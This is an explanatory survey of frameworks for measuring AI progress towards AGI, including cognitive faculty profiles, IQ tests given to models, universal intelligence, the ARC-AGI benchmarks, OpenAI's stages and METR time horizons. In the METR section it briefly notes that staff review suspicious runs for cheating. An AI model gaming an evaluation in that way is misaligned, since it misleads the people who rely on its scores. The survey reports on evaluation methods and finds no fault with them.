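Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own list draws on evidence beyond factor analysis, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind.

It has ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

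Both lists have ten items, but they divide the mind quite differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | A tenth of the total | Part of memory |
| Speed | A tenth of the total | Outside the ten; measured separately |
| Planning | One point, under reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Social understanding | Spread over several abilities | A faculty of its own |
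| Knowing one's own limits | No separate ability | A faculty of its own, metacognition |

Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out creativity because judgements of quality are so subjective, but they include some of the processes behind it, such as switching between ways of thinking. These reasons are sensible, but they show that psychology has no single agreed list for AI researchers to adopt, so someone still has to decide what counts as a separate ability.

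The evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile.

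Burnell and colleagues explain how to read a system's profile without combining its scores into a total. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although even a large sample may miss the most able people. They want error bars on every result, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and a task might not isolate the ability it is meant to test.

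The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems because several faculties lacked good tests and many existing tests were public. To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model's decisions to answer or abstain match its stated confidence. A model may correctly report that it is unsure and then answer anyway, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

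Turn Bench, which won a prize for testing executive functions, consists of simple games whose rules or goals change midway. In one, the player can either gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by co-creator zxsimon, describes a game in which the model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake. Five people who tried the games found them easy, which is a useful check, but they are far from the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want.

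Some people dispute the quality of the winning entries. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints from an online forum that an AI wrote another of the grand prize entries. Even if that is true, it does not show that the test is bad.

### The OECD's indicators

In June 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises on economic policy, published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The report rates AI on nine scales with five levels each, where level 5 means that AI matches the full human ability. Panels of experts in AI and psychology drew up the scales and judged where the best systems stood in late 2024.

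| Level in late 2024 | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The OECD includes physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, because it wants to help governments anticipate changes in work and education. Like Burnell and colleagues, it gives no total score. It describes each level in writing, so an official can look up what "level 3" means without understanding percentiles. However, the scales are broad. Knowledge, learning and memory share a single level, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storing new memories. The ratings also predate GPT-5, so they do not describe AI in late 2026.

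### Giving AI an IQ test

A more direct approach is to give an AI the same test that a psychologist would give a person. In an early attempt that made headlines in 2017, Feng Liu, Yong Shi and Ying Liu ranked search engines and voice assistants alongside children. On their scale, Google scored about 47 in 2016 and Apple's Siri about 24, while a six-year-old scored 55.5 and an 18-year-old 97. These scores differ from standard IQ scores, which compare people with others of their own age, so that the average six-year-old and the average 18-year-old both score 100. The researchers also devised their own questions, partly to test whether a system could take in and give out information in different forms, which any child can do but search engines at the time could not.

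In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), one of the tests psychologists use most, into text and image prompts for six models from 2023 and 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers by the normal rules. The researchers had to leave out the processing speed tests because they involve drawing or marking a page.

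The WAIS-IV sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone *z* standard deviations above average therefore scores 100 + 15*z*, and about 98% of people score below 130.

| Model | Verbal comprehension (percentile) | Working memory (percentile) | Perceptual reasoning (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | 50 (<0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (>99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
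| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (<0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 50 (<0.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | 52 (<0.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |

Four of the six models fit the study's main finding, scoring above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory and below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored at the 82nd percentile on verbal comprehension, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached the 10th on perceptual reasoning, helped by a median score on a puzzle about balancing scales. All six did extremely badly at spotting what was missing from a picture.

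A single IQ score would have hidden the differences among GPT-4o's three scores. Their average is 116. A person with that score would be somewhat brighter than most, but would probably not have GPT-4o's combination of strengths and weaknesses.

The WAIS-IV is not much use for tracking further progress, because many of the scores were already at its upper or lower limit. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote a harder set of 428 questions, the AIQ Benchmark. One pair of subtests puts the same kind of algebra into words and into pictures, which helps to separate a model's reasoning from its eyesight. These are the percentages that three generations of Google's Gemini models answered correctly:

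| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models reason much better in language than in images, and that scaling up current designs may not be enough to fix this. The early results support these conclusions, but the later ones are less clear. The gap between the two kinds of algebra had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps partly because both tests had become too easy to show a difference. The researchers describe the ability to organise a visual scene as "largely stagnant". That fits the first few models better than the last two, whose scores for spotting what was missing rose to 69% and then 80%.

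The AIQ has no human norms, so these percentages also do not show how the newest models compare with people. A score of 80% could be far above or far below the average person's. The claim that AI is below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning applies only to models from 2023 and 2024.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

The main objection to all these scores is that a test may be valid for people and still measure something else in a machine. In a WAIS-IV test of working memory, for example, a psychologist reads out a string of digits, and the person has to hold them in mind to repeat them. A language model given the digits in a prompt can still refer to them while it answers. The AIQ version of this test prints a string of up to 1,600 items and asks which of four options matches it. A person with the page in front of them could do this by checking one item at a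 time. The test does measure accuracy over long inputs, but a score above the 99.9th percentile does not mean that the model has an outstanding memory in the human sense.

Abilities that are correlated in people may also not be correlated in AI models. Vocabulary tests are useful for people because those who know many words also tend to know many facts and reason well. The loadings in a factor analysis summarise such patterns, but they are calculated from human scores, and a model trained on billions of pages of text need not show the same patterns. On the WAIS-IV, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest possible score for general information but was at the 9th percentile for vocabulary. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no basis for assuming that a model's abilities are related to one another as they are in a human brain.

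Burnell and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, grade only what a system can do. They accept that a model may not remember things as a person does, provided that it keeps track of them over time. If a score is only a claim about performance, this answers the objection that models and people work differently. But the problem partly remains, because Burnell and colleagues also want each test to isolate one faculty. They point out that a history quiz no longer tests a model's memory if the model can look up the events on the internet.

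Another reply is to use more and better tests. A model might pass one reasoning task by a shortcut, but it is less likely to find a shortcut for each of a dozen private tasks in different formats. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly test many narrow abilities and reword the questions. This makes a high score more convincing, but helps less where the whole format works differently for a machine, as with the digits.

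Researchers could also look for the structure of ability in AI systems by giving many models many tests and analysing the correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), both cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found that performance on a variety of tests is highly correlated with the computing power used to train a model. So there may be something like a general factor in AI, but it could simply reflect that bigger models are better at most things. That would not show that they share the human set of abilities.

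Failures are often easier to interpret than successes. If a system cannot do something that nearly all people can, it has not matched the generality of human intelligence, whatever the reason. But testers have to check that the test itself is not at fault. zxsimon worried that models playing Turn Bench might not be performing at their best, because the wording of a prompt can affect their scores.

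Human tests also assume that a person who can answer an easy question will usually answer it correctly again. Models are less consistent, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want error bars. Google has since made a separate 544-question test of reliability, which Kelly (2026) announced in November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

The strongest evidence for any of these scores would be that they predict how well AI systems do real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to success in many jobs, but zxsimon notes that there is little such evidence for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show what a weakness in each faculty means in practice, and they recommend that anyone deploying a system also test it on the actual job.

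## Measures of learning ability and of intelligence in general

The schemes described so far all start from things people can do. Some researchers think any list of human tasks misses the most important part of intelligence, the ability to cope with something new. A program may do a task well only because engineers prepared it for that task, and then fail when the task changes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Lists of tasks also go out of date. Memorising numbers and doing arithmetic once seemed to be signs of intelligence, but both are now trivial for a machine.

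Morris et al. and Burnell et al. include learning among the abilities they would test. Other researchers define intelligence mainly as the ability to adapt to the unfamiliar.

### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ was unsuitable because it compares a person with a group of similar people, and there is no stable group of similar machines.

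In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to find out which actions bring rewards, like an animal trained with food. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

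An agent's universal intelligence is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Υ* (upsilon) | The universal intelligence score |
| *π* | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
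| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine" |
| *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> | The total reward that agent *π* can expect to earn in environment *μ* |

The set *E* is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests often depend on this principle. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58.

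A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, because even one with very intricate rules is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit even obvious patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some pattern it could use. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Human brains are specialised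 for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. The weights largely determine the score, and the environments people care about are not necessarily the simple ones.

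### Why nobody can compute it

No computer can calculate *K* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether the ones still running will ever finish. The formula also sums over infinitely many environments, each of which can last forever.

Legg and Hutter accept this, because they meant to define intelligence, not to test it. They compare their definition with that of a random sequence as one with no patterns at all. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many. If statisticians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have constructed a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed. A definition of AGI as a high score on a particular benchmark has the same weakness.

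### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. An environment that takes only a few characters to describe in one language may take many in another. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. This change hardly matters for an environment that takes a million bits to describe, but even a few bits can make a big difference for the simplest environments, which have most of the weight.

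Suppose there are two environments, X and Y. On one machine, X takes 2 bits to describe and Y takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231. On another machine, X might take 5 bits and Y 2, which swaps the weights.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X takes 2 bits and Y takes 5 | Score if X takes 5 bits and Y takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
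| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.231** | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | **0.266** |

Agent A is more intelligent according to the first machine and agent B according to the second, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any AIXI built for one reference machine, there is an environment in which the AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, the AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that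 starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter was criticizing his own work, since he had helped to devise both the measure and AIXI.

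A possible defence of the formula is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify a natural one. One researcher looked for the machines that others can imitate most easily, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short program to imitate some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The proofs show that the formula alone cannot rank real AI systems, because someone has to choose the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues had to for their ten abilities. They do not show that two ordinary machines would disagree much about those systems.

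Leike and Hutter also prove that if rewards in the distant future count for little, an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. This is awkward for a measure of adaptability, because such an agent would not learn anything, though its table would be absurdly large. Someone who thinks that intelligence is the process of learning would object to giving it a high score, but Legg and Hutter would not, since they care only about how well an agent performs and not about how it works inside.

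### A test that adapts to whoever takes it

Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical version, which they said was "not straightforward" to build. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already made more extensive changes. They designed an "anytime" test, which testers can stop at any moment and which gives a better estimate the longer it runs. They meant it to suit any examinee, including apes, people and very fast programs.

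Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found several faults in the original measure besides its being impossible to compute. The weights shrink so quickly as environments get more complex that the 16 or so simplest would account for about 95% of the score, so a highly intelligent agent that was bad at very simple tasks would score poorly. Many environments, such as those that always give the same reward, would also be useless for comparing agents.

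| Problem | Solution in the anytime test |
|---|---|
| There are infinitely many environments, and each lasts forever | A sample of environments with limited time in each |
| Complexity is impossible to compute | A computable measure that also counts running time |
| In some environments, actions make no difference | Only environments where the agent can always still affect its rewards |
| Random actions may earn a lot | Rewards between −1 and 1, in environments where random actions earn 0 on average |
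| Very simple environments dominate the score | Difficulty that rises and falls with the agent's results |

The new measure of complexity adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. For example, with logarithms to base 2, a 10-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps per turn has a complexity of 20. A 12-bit program that needs up to 16 steps per turn has a complexity of 16, so it counts as simpler even though it is longer. Including response time keeps out environments so slow that an examinee might wait hours for each response.

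The test starts with the simplest environments and allows very little time in each, perhaps a microsecond. The time increases until the examinee can act, which for a person might require a second or more. Environments become more complex when the examinee does well and simpler when it does badly. No environment appears twice, so examinees gain nothing by memorising them. The result still depends on the reference machine, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that dependence to weaken as the number of environments and the time in each increase.

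In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive difficulty, to 20 staff and PhD students at a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Each examinee moved around seven small networks of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil also moved around, in repeating patterns, and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The examinee had to work out which was which and where they would go next.

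The people scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. The small sample may partly explain the result, as may their tuning of the algorithm's settings for environments like these. But they suspect that giving simple environments most of the weight is a deeper problem. Such environments contain simple patterns and rarely involve rich interaction, so people gain little from their social skills or their ability to build on what they already know. The researchers recommend giving more weight to environments where those abilities matter. That would probably improve the test, but someone would have to decide which abilities matter, a kind of decision Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid by basing their measure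 on computation alone.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has practised. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that Chollet treats intelligence as a process and skill as its result.

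He makes this distinction because developers can use enough training data or built-in knowledge to make a program arbitrarily good at a game, even if it could never learn another one. A high score at the game therefore shows little about the program's intelligence unless one also knows what data and knowledge the program was given.

Chollet's definition has a mathematical form. Leaving out how it averages over different tasks and ways of teaching them, its core is

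efficiency = (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs become equally good at the same unfamiliar game. Both start with one unit of relevant knowledge, but the first needs one unit of experience and the second needs seven. The first uses two units in total and the second uses eight, so the first is four times as efficient. The full formula measures knowledge and experience with the same mathematics of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

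These researchers disagree about whether efficiency belongs in a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, because slow learners miss out on rewards, but it does not account for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that if computation is left out, a program that searches through every possibility might count as intelligent. Chollet's main formula accounts for knowledge and experience, and he also discusses efficiency in the use of computation, time and energy, and in the risks taken.

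*On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all that people ordinarily mean by intelligence. An AI system that has already absorbed most of what professionals know might do much of their work even if it learns inefficiently, yet it would get a low grade under Chollet's definition.

### The three ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a set of puzzles called ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Prior knowledge and experience are hard to measure, so the puzzles are meant to make them matter as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles depend only on basic ideas that people learn very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has its own rule,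 so memorising the answers to old puzzles should not help much with new ones.

| Benchmark | Task | Main change | AI systems that caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind pairs of coloured grids | – | OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder puzzles of the same kind | More resistant to brute-force computation | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
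| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play unfamiliar games without instructions | Counts how many actions the player needs | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The first version of ARC-AGI went unbeaten for five years. In December 2024, o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored about 76% within a cost limit and about 88% with more than a hundred times as much computation. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems beat the benchmark by scaling up computation, and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was designed to be harder to beat that way. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limited computation, scored 24% on the private puzzles. Without that limit, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

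Scores like these show how many puzzles a system solved, but not how efficiently it solved them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Someone who looks only at accuracy would miss this difference in computation.

The third version includes one kind of efficiency in the score. A player has to explore each game, discover its goal, work out how it behaves and plan what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considers data, time, computation and risk as possible measures of efficiency, but chooses the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. This measure works for both people and machines, and it reflects some of the risk, since any action can lose progress or end in death. To beat the benchmark, an AI system has to be at least as efficient as people on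 average across all the private games. However, the measure doesn't limit computation between actions, so a model that uses an enormous amount of it on each move can get the same score as a person who plays almost by instinct.

The third version lasted about six months before GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score with OpenAI's own harness. The model used fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

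ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, warns against treating high scores on them as proof of AGI. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize aims to measure progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. Saturation shows that AI can now handle that kind of unfamiliar problem, but not that it can learn everything people can. A saturated benchmark also no longer helps to tell the best systems apart.

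*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related concern that the benchmarks may measure skill at a particular class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Their history partly supports this. Models had done well on the grid puzzles by early 2026, but they scored only about 1% on their first attempts at the games of ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles had measured a general ability to learn, the models should have done better on the games. However, AI systems took five years to catch up on the first version, about one year on the second and about six months on the third. This suggests that they are getting better at learning unfamiliar tasks, though developers may also be getting better at preparing models for this series of tests.

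### From the median person to the theoretical limit

Legg and Hutter returned to universal intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and other colleagues. It presents machine intelligence as a continuum with three reference points: AGI, at roughly the level of the median person; ASI, beyond large, well-coordinated organisations of experts; and "Universal AI", represented by AIXI, at the upper end. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, but Genewein and colleagues expect that increasingly powerful superintelligences could come closer to it.

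Genewein and colleagues do not set sharp thresholds between these points. They argue that the universal intelligence score varies continuously, and that AGI and ASI only need to be far apart for their purpose of studying how AI might develop beyond the human level. An AI that matched human experts at everything but never surpassed them would fall between the two. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but see no need to give it a separate level.

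They consider a sharper definition, under which AI would count as superintelligent once it did just as well alone as together with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it. It could be much harder to meet than their own definition, because people may remain able to contribute for a long time by using AI. It could also wrongly suggest that people would no longer matter, although someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

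AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison on the continuum is with the method used to train a language model, not with the finished model. The score would then cover everything the system did over its lifetime, including its early mistakes. Alternatively, one could compare the finished model with an AIXI that had received the same training data. A more specialised system might then beat AIXI on a few benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually win as the range of tasks grew. AIXI would get the highest weighted average reward across environments, though not the highest reward in every one.

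Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally or calculate it for any AI system, so the continuum cannot show how far a particular model is from AGI or ASI. They mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of how useful an AI would be in our world. Testers could consider only tasks that interest people, but this would weaken or remove the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. Genewein and colleagues also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

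That choice can even affect whether the scale is a continuum. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999. This is another contrived case, but it shows that a smooth scale is not guaranteed. Even if the overall score rises smoothly with more computation, as Genewein and colleagues expect it would with ideal algorithms, an AI system's ability at particular tasks may improve unevenly.

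Their approach has an advantage over a scale that ends at the human level, because it can also cover systems beyond that level. Genewein and colleagues think that AI progress might continue to accelerate. If it does, the arrival of AGI might be only one of a series of large changes to society, as later systems make further breakthroughs in science and technology.

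## Stages defined by the work a system can do

Other scales grade AI systems by the work they can do. An employer wants to know whether a system can finish a job, and may not care how efficiently it learned to do so or how it would score on a psychologist's test. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work".

The charter's definition concerns work, which people already count and pay for, and a system that met it would change the economy whatever its weaknesses. But "most" could refer to jobs or to wages. If desk workers made up 40% of the workforce and earned 60% of the wages, an AI that did all the desk work and nothing else would meet the definition by wages but not by jobs. The work that counts as valuable may also change. When machines do a task almost for free, people can no longer earn much from it, so the work that stays valuable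 tends to be whatever machines can't do yet.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats the definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced.

| Stage | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
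| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation |

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the outline of the scale, according to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024). According to second-hand reports, executives told the staff meeting that the company was at stage 1 and about to reach stage 2. They reportedly described stage 2 as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools.

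In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders described their progress in terms of AGI rather than the five stages. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title asks why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, collects three of their statements from a period of about ten days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Greg Brockman, the president, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI, then added that the term no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual idea.

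### Kinds of product or degrees of ability?

The stages are closer to kinds of product than to degrees of one quantity. A company could sell a chatbot, an agent and an AI-run business at the same time, and each could work well or badly. Apart from the doctorate at stage 2, OpenAI's reported definitions don't set a standard of performance. Axios suspects that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. The stages also mix ability with independence, which Morris and colleagues grade separately.

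An AI runs a shop in San Francisco, so on a literal reading the AI is at stage 5. But Huxiu reports that the AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave for staff too readily, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

A system can also reach one stage without having reached the one before. Plenty of people work competently on their own without being able to solve problems at a doctoral level, and grocery shops and taxi firms can run well without an inventor. An AI might likewise invent things without being able to work unsupervised for a week, or manage a business without ever having a new idea.

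The top of the scale is also an odd fit for human-level AI, since no individual can do the work of a large organisation. An AI that could do that work might count as superintelligent, depending on the organisation and the definition. An AI that could only do the work of a corner shop clearly would not. One that matched a large drug company would surpass any one person, but Genewein and colleagues would still not call it ASI, because they require a system to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The five stages don't mention AGI or ASI, and Goldman asks where each belongs among them.

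### Did the stages arrive in order?

AI's mathematical results in 2026 went well beyond aiding invention. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one of them from 1999. It published 249 pages of manuscripts along with proofs that a computer can check, according to Huxiu. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

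Yet AI was poor at some more ordinary professional work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm.

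The first examples of each stage arrived in roughly the right order, with chatbots in 2022, OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, practical agents in 2025 and original mathematics in 2026. AlphaFold, a narrow system that was helping biologists before ChatGPT came out, is an exception. This is a decent record for a forecast about products. But people naturally assume that a system at the fourth stage has mastered the first three, and the results of 2026 don't support that.

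### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is a more exact measure of how much work an AI system can do. It is the length of the tasks a system would complete with a stated probability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores reveal little about what a system could do in the real world.

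METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates, which matter most for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that should take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them.

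Each AI model then attempts every task six times, in a harness that supplies its tools, and METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing it, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. At the 80% horizon, (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup> is 1/4.

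LessWrong forum poster tdko noted at the time that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two horizons imply that *β* is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

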